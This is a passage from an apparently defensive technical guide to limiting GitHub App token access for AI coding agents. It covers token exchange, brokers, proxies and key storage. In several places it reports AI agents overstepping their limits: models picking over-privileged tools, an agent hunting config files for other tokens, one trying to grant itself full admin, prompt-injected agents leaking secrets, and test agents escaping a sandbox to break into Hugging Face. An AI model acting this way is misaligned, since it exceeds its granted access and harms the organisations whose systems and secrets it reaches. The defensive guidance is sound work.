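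Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, chose a stronger tool too early in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in fewer than 10%. In the 67 coding scenarios, the rates ranged from 6.0% for Claude to 65.7% for Qwen3-8B, and four of the eleven models exceeded 30%.

Models were more likely to use needlessly powerful tools after errors. GPT-5.2 began with a stronger tool in only 5 scenarios, but it turned to one in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. After such training, one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

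In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios in October with eight models and tested labels showing how powerful each tool was. Labels alone cut Qwen3.5-397B's early use of stronger tools from 38.4% to 19.1%, and adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege cut it to 2.9%. But the model still used a stronger tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios, often after each ordinary tool had failed once, although retrying any of them would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are easy to add to enforced limits but can't replace them.

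Both studies used simulated tools and deliberately included some that were more powerful than the tasks required, so their rates don't predict how often a coding agent will misuse a real token. Newer models may also do better. The large differences between models are still a good reason to set limits outside the agent. Leaving the Administration permission off a token stops the agent from using it, whichever model the agent runs on. Without such limits, an organisation would have to test whether each new model avoids using excess permissions, and it may change models several times a year.

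### Asking a person to approve each step

Another way to handle broad permissions is to have the agent ask before each risky action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of such prompts. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also commissioned an experiment to see whether people notice a dangerous request. The researchers replaced one prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

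Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment and had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Even so, the decline over a session fits the common experience of clicking through repeated warnings.

People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected some of those plans for their quality rather than for safety reasons. Still, an organisation that wants a developer's approval will probably get more thought from her if it shows her the six repositories and the permissions once, at the start, than if it interrupts her at every push.

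### When permissions are too narrow

The most obvious drawback of narrow permissions is that a task can fail partway through. Aviator's *GitHub app permissions* explains that the company's App, which merges pull requests for customers, requests the Workflows permission because merging a pull request that changes workflow files may fail without it. In the library change, one of the five services might have a workflow file that refers to the old function. Without the Workflows permission, the agent could finish five of the pull requests and only part of the sixth, and a person would have to edit the remaining file.

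An agent's response to such a failure depends on the model. In the October tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. This behaviour is safe but not very useful, as the model completed only 19.9% of the scenarios even though a retry would have succeeded. Other agents try to get around the error. Anthropic describes one that met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A narrow token therefore gives much less protection if the agent can also reach a broader one.

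Repeated failures also push people to widen the permissions, and the wider permissions tend to remain. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

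GitHub somewhat slows the accumulation of permissions by requiring approval for new ones. When a developer adds permissions to an App's registration, the owner of each organisation that installed it has to approve them, and the installation keeps its old permissions until then. But the owner may approve out of habit, and a permission that is no longer used stays until someone removes it.

When an agent needs more access, it is best to grant it at the layer where it will last the shortest time. If the agent finds that a seventh approved repository also uses the library, a new token can include that repository, and the extra access expires within the hour. Changing the installation affects every later task, so someone who isn't waiting for the current task to finish should decide on that separately. The agent shouldn't choose the extra permissions itself. Anthropic reports a case in which Claude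 was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but an automated check stopped it.

When a permission is missing, GitHub's API refuses the request with a 403 error and lists the permissions it requires in the `X-Accepted-GitHub-Permissions` header. The agent can pass this on to a person, who can then grant the one that is missing instead of guessing at several.

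### Finding permissions that nobody uses

The same header helps to find permissions that an App no longer needs. Whoever runs the App can record the API requests its agents make over, say, 90 days, and work out which permissions those requests required. For larger logs, the Octokit project has a machine-readable package that lists the API requests each permission allows and is updated hourly, according to Pkg Stats' *app-permissions*. Git operations need a separate check, because pushing code requires the Contents permission even if the agent never uses it through the API.

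The repositories need the same review. If agents requested tokens for only 14 of the 20 approved repositories in those 90 days, the owner can ask the teams responsible for the other six whether they still want an agent there.

It is sensible to leave a permission out of new tokens for a few weeks before removing it from the registration. If a task fails, whoever runs the App can put the permission back into the next token at once, whereas restoring it to the registration would require the owner's approval again. A permission that agents use only for a yearly release may go unused for months, so it helps to ask the teams as well as read the logs.

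The logs can also make an agent seem to need more access than it does, because it may have used a stronger permission when a weaker one would have been enough. In their proposal for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a regular audit should propose removing access an agent hasn't used and adding access it repeatedly requests, with the owner deciding each case. They point out that frequent use shows a need for some access but doesn't show that permanent access is safe. If the logs show that an agent edits workflow files every week, the owner should find out why before making the permission permanent.

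## Issuing a token for one task

The library change needs write access to code and pull requests in six repositories. A program that holds the App's signing key (ideally not the agent itself) requests a token with those limits from GitHub. It signs a short statement that it is the App, sends this with a list of the repositories and permissions, and receives an installation token that works for one hour.

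### The App's signed statement

The statement is a JSON Web Token, or JWT, a standard format for a few facts followed by a cryptographic signature. The program signs it with the App's private key, and GitHub checks the signature with the matching public key, so the private key never has to travel. GitHub's *About JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)* requires these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The App's ID, which GitHub uses to find the right public key |
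| `iat` | The time of signing; GitHub recommends setting it 60 seconds in the past, in case the two clocks differ |
| `exp` | The time the statement stops working, at most 10 minutes ahead |
| `alg` | The signing method, which must be RS256 |

If a program requests the full 10 minutes and its clock runs two minutes fast, the expiry time is actually 12 minutes away. In the forum thread *Github Apps Token*, a developer's request was refused because `exp` was "too far in the future", although the same code had worked before. A fast clock is a likely cause. Requesting five minutes avoids the problem and leaves enough time, since the exchange takes seconds.

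Until it expires, the statement is more powerful than the token it is used to obtain. It isn't tied to a task or even to one organisation. Anyone who copies it can request a token for everything the App can reach, and can also suspend or uninstall the App. The agent should therefore never have access to it.

### The request and the response

The program also needs the installation's ID, which appears in the address of the installation's settings page and is available through the API. An App installed in two organisations has two installations, and no single token covers both. For the library change, the request looks like this:

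```
POST /app/installations/48213/access_tokens
Authorization: Bearer SIGNED_STATEMENT
X-GitHub-Api-Version: 2026-03-10

{
  "repositories": ["shared-library", "accounts", "billing",
                   "orders", "search", "shipping"],
  "permissions": {
    "contents": "write",
    "pull_requests": "write",
    "metadata": "read"
  }
}
```

The number in the first line is the installation's ID. The `Authorization` line contains the signed statement after the word "Bearer", which GitHub requires for a JWT. The next line fixes the API version, so later changes to the API don't alter what the request means. `repositories` lists names without the organisation, because the installation already determines it. A program can send `repository_ids` instead, which is safer for a stored list because a repository keeps its ID when somebody renames it. `permissions` pairs each permission with a level.

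GitHub's response, shortened here to one repository and a few of its many details, has this form:

```
Status: 201

{
  "token": "ghs_...",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-07T10:00:00Z",
  "permissions": {
    "contents": "write",
    "pull_requests": "write",
    "metadata": "read"
  },
  "repository_selection": "selected",
  "repositories": [
    { "id": 501, "name": "shared-library", "private": true }
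  ]
}
```

Status 201 means GitHub has created the token. The `token` field contains the secret. According to GitHub, the agent puts it in the `Authorization` header of its API requests and uses it as the password when Git connects over HTTPS, with `x-access-token` as the username. `expires_at` gives the token's expiry time in UTC, one hour after creation. `permissions` and `repositories` list the access the token grants and the repositories it covers.

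The program should compare those two fields with the task before it passes the token on. Checking `repository_selection` isn't enough, because the owner installed the App on 20 selected repositories and a token for all 20 would also show "selected". The full response should list exactly six repositories.

### Requests that leave out a list

Either list can be omitted (GitHub, 2024). If the request omits `repositories`, the token has the requested permissions on all 20 approved repositories. If it omits `permissions`, the token has every permission the installation has, but only on the six repositories.

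Ready-made tools often keep these defaults. One example is GitHub's tool for automated jobs, documented in Ecosyste.ms' *Create GitHub App Token*. If its settings name no owner or repositories, the tool requests a token for the current repository only. If the settings name only the owner, the token covers the whole installation. In the example, adding that line would expand the agent's access from 1 repository to 20. The tool also requests all the installation's permissions unless the settings list some, though its manual recommends listing them.

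GitHub introduced the limit of 500 named repositories in February 2024 to protect its service from very complex requests. It also limited requests that list permissions but no repositories when the App is installed on selected repositories. Requests over this second limit return the error "Too many repositories for installation", for which GitHub suggests four remedies. Requesting fewer permissions or removing repositories from the installation also improves security, but installing the App on all repositories or requesting a token with no limits gives the agent more access. Listing the repositories in batches avoids the second limit.

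### The longer tokens of 2026

In April 2026, GitHub (2026) began replacing 40-character installation tokens with tokens of about 520 characters, starting with its own products and planning to reach other Apps by late June. A new token consists of the old prefix `ghs_`, the App's ID and a JWT. GitHub signs this JWT, which is separate from the statement the App signs. GitHub calls the format stateless, which generally means that a server can check a token from its contents and signature without looking up a stored record. GitHub cites speed and reliability as its reasons for the change.

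The change breaks code that relies on the old token format. A database column with room for 40 characters can't hold the new token, and the common test `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}` fails because the new tokens contain underscores and dots. People notice when a program rejects a valid token, but a filter that uses the same test to remove tokens from logs is more worrying, because it would fail without an error and leave live tokens in the log.

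In May, GitHub (2026) recommended the pattern `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9\.\-_]{36,}`, which matches both formats. Programs shouldn't read or check the token's contents, because GitHub may change them. GitHub also provided a temporary request header, `X-GitHub-Stateless-S2S-Token`, that let developers request and test either format. GitHub silently ignores any value other than `enabled` or `disabled`, so a developer who wrote `true` may have tested the old format while believing it was the new one. GitHub Enterprise Server keeps the short tokens, so a company that uses both versions of GitHub must handle both formats.

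### Exposure in repository-hours

A simple way to compare credentials is to multiply the number of repositories each one covers by the number of hours it works.

| Credential | Repositories × hours | Repository-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Personal access token for all 120 repositories, valid for a year | 120 × 8,760 | 1,051,200 |
| Fine-grained personal token for the six, with the shortest lifetime | 6 × 24 | 144 |
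| Installation token with the repository list left out | 20 × 1 | 20 |
| Installation token for the task | 6 × 1 | 6 |
| The same token, revoked when the job ends at 40 minutes | 6 × 2/3 | 4 |

The request has no field for a shorter lifetime, so the only way to get from 6 to 4 is to revoke the token early. Some tools obscure this. For example, fnox, a program that supplies secrets to other programs, has a `duration` setting with a default of 15 minutes, but its manual, *GitHub App*, notes that the tokens last about an hour regardless.

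The year-long token has 175,200 times the exposure of the task token because it lasts 8,760 times as long and covers 20 times as many repositories. Limiting the number of repositories can still matter as much as limiting the lifetime, because an automated tool like the one used in Gheist may do most of its damage in the first few minutes. During those minutes, whether the token covers 6 repositories or 120 matters far more than when it expires.

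Repository-hours are a bound on where and for how long someone could misuse a credential, not a probability of harm. A repository of old documentation counts the same as the payroll code, and a read-only token counts the same as one that can write. The measure is useful for comparing two ways of setting up the same task, where most of these factors stay equal.

### Jobs that run longer than an hour

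GitHub doesn't extend a token's life. Afoucaul (2024), in *Token seems to expire after 1h*, described a job that started another job and then checked on its progress. After exactly one hour, every check failed with "Bad credentials", and a maintainer of the token tool confirmed that this was by design. Another user in the thread had a download of large files fail because it took more than an hour, so a single Git command can run longer than its token lasts.

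A longer job therefore has to renew its token by repeating the exchange. According to Octokit's *GitHub App authentication for JavaScript*, GitHub's library does this automatically when a token expires. *GitHub App Authentication for the GitHub Agent* (Aradhyula, 2026) describes an AI agent that renews its token five minutes before expiry. The margin is useful because a push that starts in the 59th minute may still be running in the 61st. It should be longer than the longest single operation, so five minutes would have been too short for that download.

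Before renewing a token, the program should check that the task is still running, that nobody has cancelled it, and that the requester may still ask for it. It should also check which repositories are unfinished, so that the new token covers only those. If a three-hour job finishes two of its six repositories every hour, its hourly tokens can cover six, then four, then two, for a total of 12 repository-hours of access instead of 18. A library that renews tokens automatically can't make these checks because it has no information about the task.

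A token may still expire while the agent is pushing its changes. Within one repository this does little damage, because Git moves the shared branch only after the host has received the commits, so a refused push leaves the branch unchanged. Across six repositories, the agent may have pushed the library and three services when the token expires. Nothing is broken while the changes are on side branches, but if a reviewer merged the library's pull request at that point, the two remaining services could stop working. Having the agent push all six branches before it opens any pull request helps prevent this. After the token is renewed, the agent should check which branches the host already has, because a push can succeed even if the connection drops before the confirmation arrives.

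### Whether renewal makes a short lifetime pointless

A one-hour limit protects against a thief who has only the token, even if the program can renew its token indefinitely. The program uses its signing key to get a new token, and the stolen copy expires. One-hour tokens would therefore have been useless to the Gheist attackers months after a leak, however often their owners had renewed them.

The objection is right when a thief can also take the means of renewing the token. Aradhyula's instructions put the signing key in the agent's own settings, in place of a personal token that lasts 30 to 90 days. Anyone who copies those settings gets a key that never expires. The maintainer who answered Afoucaul similarly suggests giving long-running jobs the App's private key so they can renew their own tokens. This is convenient for a fixed script, but an agent that may follow planted instructions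 shouldn't have the key.

Renewal also weakens the time limit when the agent itself is misbehaving. An agent following a planted instruction, for example, keeps running and receives each new token. The organisation can cap the number of renewals, for instance at two for a job that should take two hours. The agent then loses access after three hours at the latest, even if nobody has noticed the problem.

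### Several agents at once

Ten developers may each ask for a change at the same time. If the ten tasks shared one token, it would have to cover every repository that any of them needed, and revoking it would stop all ten. Each task should have its own token, which requires only one more exchange.

Caching can undo this separation. Socket's *What is @octokit/auth-app* explains that GitHub's library stores each installation token and reuses it until it expires. This saves requests, but a new task may receive a token with only a few minutes left. The library's `refresh` option fetches a new one. Teams that write their own cache should store tokens by task, because a cache that stores them only by installation could give an agent a token that another task requested for different repositories.

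Issuing more tokens doesn't raise the limit on API requests, because GitHub counts requests for the whole installation. According to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, an installation gets at least 5,000 requests an hour, or 15,000 in an organisation on GitHub Enterprise Cloud. Elsewhere the limit grows with the number of users and repositories, up to 12,500. Ten agents sharing 5,000 requests an hour have an average of 500 each, and one that repeatedly checks whether its tests have finished can use up the others' share.

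GitHub also limits how quickly a caller can create content, generally to 80 requests a minute and 500 an hour. Opening a pull request presumably counts toward these limits. If so, a migration across 2,000 repositories would need at least four hours to open its pull requests, which is longer than any one token lasts.

### Errors and their likely causes

An agent that misreads an error may retry something that can't succeed, or give up when a short wait would have been enough. The table combines advice from Aradhyula, fnox and GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API*.

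| When | Response | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 401, `exp` too far in the future | The program's clock is fast | Correct the clock and ask for less time |
| Exchange | Any other 401 | Wrong App ID or signing key | Check that they belong together |
| Exchange | 404 | Wrong installation ID, or the App isn't installed there | Look up the ID again |
| Exchange | 422 | The request includes a repository or permission that the installation lacks | Correct the list, or ask the owner |
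| Task | 401, "Bad credentials" | The token has expired, or somebody has revoked it | Check the task, then renew once |
| Task | 403, "Resource not accessible by integration" | The token lacks a permission | Report the missing permission to a person |
| Task | 404 for a private repository that exists | The token doesn't cover it, or is no longer valid | Compare the repository with the token's list |
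| Task | 403 or 429, with `x-ratelimit-remaining` at 0 | The installation has used up its requests | Wait until the time in `x-ratelimit-reset` |

If the App cannot access a private repository, GitHub returns a 404 instead of a 403 to avoid confirming that the repository exists, but an agent might conclude that somebody has deleted it. If the agent asks for a list of the organisation's repositories, GitHub gives no error and returns only those the App can access. An agent that searches them for uses of the old function could then report that it has found every use, although it never saw the other 100 repositories.

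A 401 doesn't always mean that a token has expired. A bug report in Octokit's *Issues* describes GitHub refusing tokens in the first three seconds after creating them. On 23 May 2026, a fault in one of GitHub's caching components caused an average of 2.3% of authentication requests with installation tokens to fail over about 13 hours, according to GitHub's *Intermittent errors with app installation token authentication* (2026). If the failures were independent, a task that made 30 such requests had about an even chance of at least one failure. Waiting briefly and trying again would often have worked, so a program should do that before it abandons a task.

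An expired token can also make a finished job look like a failure. mithunpandey (2023) reported in *Do not attempt to revoke token if it already expired* that GitHub's token tool tried to revoke its token at the end of a job that ran for over an hour, and got a 401 error because the token had already expired. The maintainers have since fixed this.

### Silent fallback to a person's token

These errors are at least visible. The greater danger is that the agent's tools find another credential and carry on. GitHub's command-line program looks for a token in the environment variables `GH_TOKEN` and then `GITHUB_TOKEN`, both of which take precedence over stored credentials, according to GitHub's *gh environment*. If both are empty on a developer's laptop, the program uses her own login. Git can also fall back on another credential. According to its manual, it asks a series of credential helpers,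 small programs that supply passwords, until one provides a username and an unexpired password.

When fnox can't find the App's signing key and has no valid token stored, it prints a warning and runs the command without a token. If that command is GitHub's command-line program and the developer has logged in on the same machine, the agent acts under her name and with all her access. The task succeeds, so nobody has a reason to look for the warning.

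Aradhyula's agent is designed to fall back to a personal access token, if one is available, when it can't renew its installation token. It tries to renew again at the next call. During the fallback, its health check shows `auth_mode` as "pat", but the overall status is still "healthy". A monitoring system that reads only the status would miss the change, so the alert should depend on `auth_mode`.

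Falling back to less access is safer but still inconvenient. In Jenkins' *GitHub app token expires after 1 hours*, a user of the automation server describes a long scan that continued without a credential after its token expired. GitHub allows only 60 requests an hour without a credential, so the scan couldn't finish.

Some people deliberately replace a short-lived token with a long-lived one. In the forum thread *Github token lifetime*, a user's job outlasted its one-hour token, and the only workaround the user found was to save a personal access token in the repository's secrets. That fixes the failed job but leaves a long-lived credential there.

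The most reliable protection is to run the agent on a machine or in a container that has no other GitHub credential. Where that isn't possible, the team can clear Git's list of credential helpers by setting `credential.helper` to an empty value, then add the helper that supplies the task's token. The program that starts the agent should stop with an error if the token is missing. It can also request the current user from GitHub's API. Aradhyula notes that GitHub refuses this request for an installation token, so if the API returns a developer's name, the agent is using that developer's credential and shouldn't start.

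## Keeping the signing key and the token out of the agent's reach

The App's signing key, which GitHub calls an App's "single most valuable secret", gives a thief far more access than the token for one task. The key never expires and can be used to obtain tokens for all 20 approved repositories, so a thief who can use it for a year gets 175,200 repository-hours of access, compared with 6 from the task's token. The key also works in any other organisation where the App is installed.

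An organisation may also have more of these keys than it realises. GitHub allows up to 25 for each App so that a team can change keys without an interruption, and each key works until somebody deletes it from GitHub. An engineer who created one for a test two years ago may still have it in her downloads folder.

In May 2026, a journalist reported that a contractor for the US cybersecurity agency CISA had left credentials in a public repository. The repository went offline within hours, but a GitHub App's signing key it had contained still worked two days later, as Ayrey describes in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live*. The App could reach every repository in one of the agency's organisations. Ayrey calls this write access to the whole organisation, which is slightly too strong, because the App could read code but not change it. It could, however, change repository settings, including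 branch protection, and register machines to run automated jobs.

Scanners often label a GitHub App's key file as an ordinary private key because the App's ID is usually stored somewhere else. GitHub lists a fingerprint for each key on the App's settings page, so an administrator who finds a stray key file can compute its fingerprint and look for a match.

### The CodeRabbit case

CodeRabbit sells an AI code reviewer that works as a GitHub App and reads and comments on new pull requests. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) explains how researchers at Kudelski Security obtained the App's signing key in January 2025.

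Besides its language model, CodeRabbit ran dozens of code-checking programs on customers' changes. One of these, RuboCop, takes its settings from the repository it is checking, and those settings can make it load more code. Anyone who opened a pull request, even on a free trial, could therefore run a program on CodeRabbit's server. The server kept the signing key, database passwords and keys for AI services in environment variables, which are named values that a program normally passes on to any other program it starts.

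The attack worked without tricking the language model. The server ran the code even though the model commented on the researchers' pull request that the change was a critical security risk.

CodeRabbit normally ran such programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the company's secrets. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), RuboCop was running outside the sandbox by mistake. The company disabled RuboCop within an hour of the report, replaced the exposed secrets within three hours and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. It found no evidence that anyone else had gained access.

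The App had over 80,000 installations, each covering at least one repository, with permission to write code. The figure of a million repositories in Amiet's title is CodeRabbit's own count of the repositories it reviews. Amiet notes that it probably includes some on GitLab and on companies' own servers, which a GitHub key can't access. The researchers tried the key on only a few installations, to avoid disrupting the service. They inferred what else it could access from how GitHub Apps work, which is a safe inference.

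GitHub confirms that an App's installation access tokens last an hour. Amiet's post mistakenly gives their limit as 10 minutes, which is the limit for the JWT an App signs. The difference hardly matters here, because a thief with the signing key can replace each token as it expires.

Customers could do little to protect themselves except install the App on fewer repositories, and CodeRabbit couldn't have protected them by requesting narrower tokens.

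Amiet considers it impossible to stop every one of dozens of changing tools from running an outsider's code, and recommends running them where there is nothing to steal. The history of Qodo, a competing reviewer, supports this. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes how the company tried to block dangerous settings by name and how Amiet got around the list twice. A flaw in Qodo's hosted version, which had over 15,000 installations, then exposed a cloud administrator's key in the server's environment variables. Months later, a different flaw exposed the same key because nobody had replaced it. Qodo had fixed all the flaws by October 2025. A leaked administrator's key can be as serious as a leaked signing key, because a cloud administrator can usually gain access to any secrets stored in the account.

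### Five designs

A coding agent has to build software and run its tests, so it regularly runs code from repositories. That code can read whatever is on the agent's machine, even if the model never follows a planted instruction. The organisation therefore has to decide where to keep the signing key and the token.

| Design | What a compromised agent could take | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
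| Key in a workflow secret | The signing key, if it can get at the job's secrets | Write to all 20 repositories until somebody deletes the key |
| Key in a token broker | Its current token, and any password it uses for the broker | Use the token for up to an hour, and request any others the broker's rules allow |
| Key that only signs, in a key-management service | The same as with a broker, if only the broker may sign | The same; if the agent itself may sign, anything the App can do |
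| Workload identity | Its current token, and a short-lived proof of which job it is | Request the tokens that the rules allow for that job, while the job runs |
| Proxy that adds the token | No GitHub credential | Make any request the proxy allows, until the proxy stops forwarding |

An organisation can combine a broker with a key-management service to protect the broker's signing key, workload identity to replace the password the agent would use to log in to the broker, and a proxy to protect the token.

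### A key in a workflow secret

The quickest design uses GitHub Actions. GitHub's *Keeping your API credentials secure* explains that a team can store a credential as an encrypted secret, which a workflow can read. Setup takes a few minutes and needs no other service. The encryption protects the stored copy, but the job needs the key in readable form to sign with it. If the agent runs in the same job, it is on the same machine as the readable key.

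A team can use the key in one step and give the agent only the resulting token, but it is hard to keep secrets from a program on the same machine. Microsoft showed this in June 2026 with a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside a workflow job. As a precaution, if people without write access could trigger the agent, its command-line tool ran in a sandbox without the job's secrets, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox. In Microsoft's laboratory test, planted text led the agent to use that tool to read the main program's environment variables, which included the Anthropic API key and might have included other credentials in another workflow. Neither the model's safety training nor GitHub's secret scanner prevented the leak. Microsoft had reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in version 2.1.128 by blocking the tool's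 access to the system files involved.

Other agents had similar flaws. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that the security company Novee found critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in the vendors' own repositories, which used the default settings. According to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, the flaw in Google's Gemini CLI exposed credentials held by the program that had started the agent. The vendors have issued fixes, but if they couldn't reliably keep a job's secrets from an agent, most of their customers probably can't either.

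Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two", which resembles the limit that Parkinson and colleagues propose but also counts the ability to make changes. An agent that reads issues and opens pull requests already combines untrusted input with that ability, so it shouldn't also have access to secrets. On a strict reading, private code is sensitive too, so the rule would forbid most coding agents. Few organisations will go that far, but keeping the signing key from the agent is a much smaller sacrifice because the agent never needs it.

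### A token broker

A *token broker* is a service that holds the signing key and issues narrowly scoped tokens to authorized agents. The agent, or preferably the program that starts it, sends the broker a request. The broker checks the request, carries out the exchange with GitHub and returns only the token.

One open-source example is octo-sts (2026), a GitHub App from the software company Chainguard. Moore's *Open sourcing Octo STS* describes it as a security token service, which checks the caller and then exchanges a short-lived credential from another system for a short-lived one of its own. Cloud providers already offered such services for their own platforms, but GitHub didn't, so Chainguard built one for it.

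How much a broker helps depends on its rules. If it gives any caller a token for any approved repository, it protects the key but not much else. A compromised agent could request a token for one repository after another until it had write access to all 20.

The broker is also an attractive target because it holds the key. CodeRabbit's server held the key and requested tokens, as a broker does, but it also ran strangers' code. A broker should therefore never run anything from a repository, and its decisions shouldn't depend on a language model that reads text from outsiders.

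An organisation that installs another company's broker App depends on that company to protect the key, as CodeRabbit's customers did. Running the broker in-house is safer for an App that can write code.

### A key that never leaves the key-management service

A broker that keeps the key in an environment variable can leak it the same way CodeRabbit's server did. A key-management service, such as Azure Key Vault or AWS KMS, avoids this by storing the key and doing the signing itself. *Protect your GitHub App private keys with Azure Key Vault* (Wilcox, 2026) describes how Microsoft does this for many of its own GitHub Apps. The program prepares the statement and sends it to the vault, which returns a signature. The program then attaches the signature and sends the signed statement to GitHub. The program has permission to sign with the key but not to read it.

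Key Vault can store the signing key file as a "secret" or as a "key", and it is easy to choose the wrong one. Programs can read a secret back out, which exposes the signing key on any machine that uses it. If the file is stored as a "key", the program receives only signatures.

GitHub creates the signing key and downloads it to somebody's computer, so a copy exists outside the vault at first. Wilcox advises uploading the key immediately and deleting the file. Octokit's JavaScript library used to require the key itself, which discouraged this design. Wilcox contributed a change that lets the library also accept a function that requests a signature from elsewhere.

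Chinmina, a token broker, can keep its signing key in AWS KMS. Its process then needs permission only to call the "Sign" operation, and only on a key with a particular alias. Staff can later point the alias at a new key without changing the broker's permissions.

An intruder who takes over the broker can't copy the key but can still obtain signatures and use them to get tokens for the whole installation. The agent therefore shouldn't have permission to sign. Microsoft Azure's *Set Up GitHub BYO App Connector* gives this permission to the identity of an AI agent service. The guide's App can only read code, which limits the risk. The same arrangement would be dangerous with an App that can write if the agent's commands could use that identity. The guide also warns that granting permission for a whole vault, instead of one key, lets the identity use the other keys in it.

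If an intruder gains permission to sign, the organisation should delete the key on GitHub as well as revoke that permission, even though nobody has copied the key. The vault signs whatever dates the program submits, so the intruder could have collected signed statements that only become valid later.

### Workload identity

If an agent identifies itself to the broker with a stored password, anyone who copies the password can request tokens from anywhere until somebody changes it. *Workload identity* replaces the stored password with a short-lived, signed statement from the platform that runs the job. The statement identifies the job, for example, as a GitHub Actions job from the main branch of a certain repository. The broker checks the platform's signature and looks up which tokens such a job may have. These statements usually follow the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard.

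GitHub Apps can't use a workload identity statement in place of a signing key, as Wilcox noted in March 2026, so the key still has to be stored somewhere. But the broker can use workload identity when it asks the vault for a signature, which leaves the key inside the vault as the only permanent secret.

In octo-sts, the rules for a repository can be stored in a file in that repository. If the organisation in the example starts its agents from a repository called `agent-runner`, the file in one of the services could look like this:

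```
issuer: https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com
subject: repo:example-org/agent-runner:ref:refs/heads/main
permissions:
  contents: write
  pull_requests: write
```

`issuer` is the platform that must have signed the statement, `subject` is the repository and branch the job must come from, and `permissions` lists what the token allows.

octo-sts recommends an exact match for the `subject` line where possible. A pattern that accepted every branch of `agent-runner` would also accept a job from a side branch, where people can often push without review. One example in the octo-sts manual accepts any Google account with a Chainguard email address. That is reasonable for reading code, as in the example, but the same pattern with write permission would let every employee change the repository.

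The file also needs protection. octo-sts keeps it in `.github/chainguard`, so an agent with write access to Contents can edit it even without the Workflows permission. If the agent could also merge its edit, it could give itself more access.

Some products use workload identity but issue broad tokens. Since release 2026.2, Octopus Deploy, which makes deployment software, has offered the exchange to self-hosted customers. Its short-lived tokens cover all the repositories that the customer has granted to its App, which in the example would be 20 instead of six.

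The broker can use workload identity to verify which job sent a request, but not whether the agent in that job is following planted instructions. A hijacked agent is still running in the right job on the right branch, so the broker will accept its requests. The organisation can reduce this risk by having a separate job obtain the token before the agent starts, and giving the agent's job no identity of its own.

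### A proxy that adds the token

With a broker, the agent still has a token it could leak. A *credential proxy*, which runs on another machine, avoids this. The agent sends it requests without a credential, and the proxy adds the token and forwards them to GitHub.

OneCLI makes a gateway of this kind that also holds the signing key and renews the tokens. An administrator chooses which tools each agent may use freely, which need a person's approval and which it can't use. The gateway checks these rules before it adds the token, so a blocked request never reaches GitHub.

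A proxy can set finer limits than GitHub's permissions. For example, it can let an agent push code but block its API requests to merge. Pushes directly to the main branch are harder to block because the proxy would have to interpret Git traffic. The repository therefore still needs branch rules. An organisation should also check that a proxy handles Git operations. OneCLI's description, for example, covers requests to `api.github.com`, but clones and pushes go to `github.com`.

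A compromised agent behind a proxy can still push harmful code to any repository the proxy lets it change. But it can't pass the token to someone else, and its access ends as soon as the proxy stops forwarding its requests. The token should still cover only the task's six repositories, in case the proxy's rules contain a mistake.

The proxy has to decrypt the agent's traffic to add the token, so all the private code the agent reads or writes passes through it unencrypted. If the proxy fails, every agent that depends on it stops working. It also can't protect other credentials the agent can reach.

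### Agents that use credentials they find

Agents can go much further than the one Anthropic described, which searched configuration files for other tokens after an authentication error. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment with some safeguards off. According to OpenAI, the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Along the way, they used credentials that other organisations had left publicly exposed.

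Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agent carried out about 17,600 actions in four and a half days. It found a key for signing identity tokens among the secrets of a group of servers, which let it make valid tokens instead of stealing them. It also gained write access to code and pull requests through a compromised GitHub App, although a later review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes.

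The incident shows that a capable agent can recognise a signing key and use it, so hiding a key in an obscure folder is no protection. OpenAI had given these agents a hacking task, so the incident doesn't indicate how often an agent would do this while updating a library.

The agent also abused workload identity. It read a server's cloud credentials from the internal service that supplies them, then used those credentials to request more tokens. Hugging Face has since blocked its workloads from that service. Anyone who sets up a coding agent can likewise block the agent's access, unless the agent needs the service. Scanning repositories for secrets before an agent works on them also helps, because a clone includes any credential ever committed, even if a later commit removed it.

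### What a broker should check before it issues a token

A broker should refuse any request that fails one of these checks:

1. The platform's signature on the identity statement is valid, the statement is current and intended for this broker, and it names exactly the expected job.
2. The repositories and permissions match a record of the task that the agent can't edit. The agent may ask for less than the record allows, but never for more.
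3. The requester has the authority to ask for this change.
4. The request stays within fixed limits that apply to every task. In the example, these are the 20 approved repositories and a ban on permissions such as Administration and Secrets.
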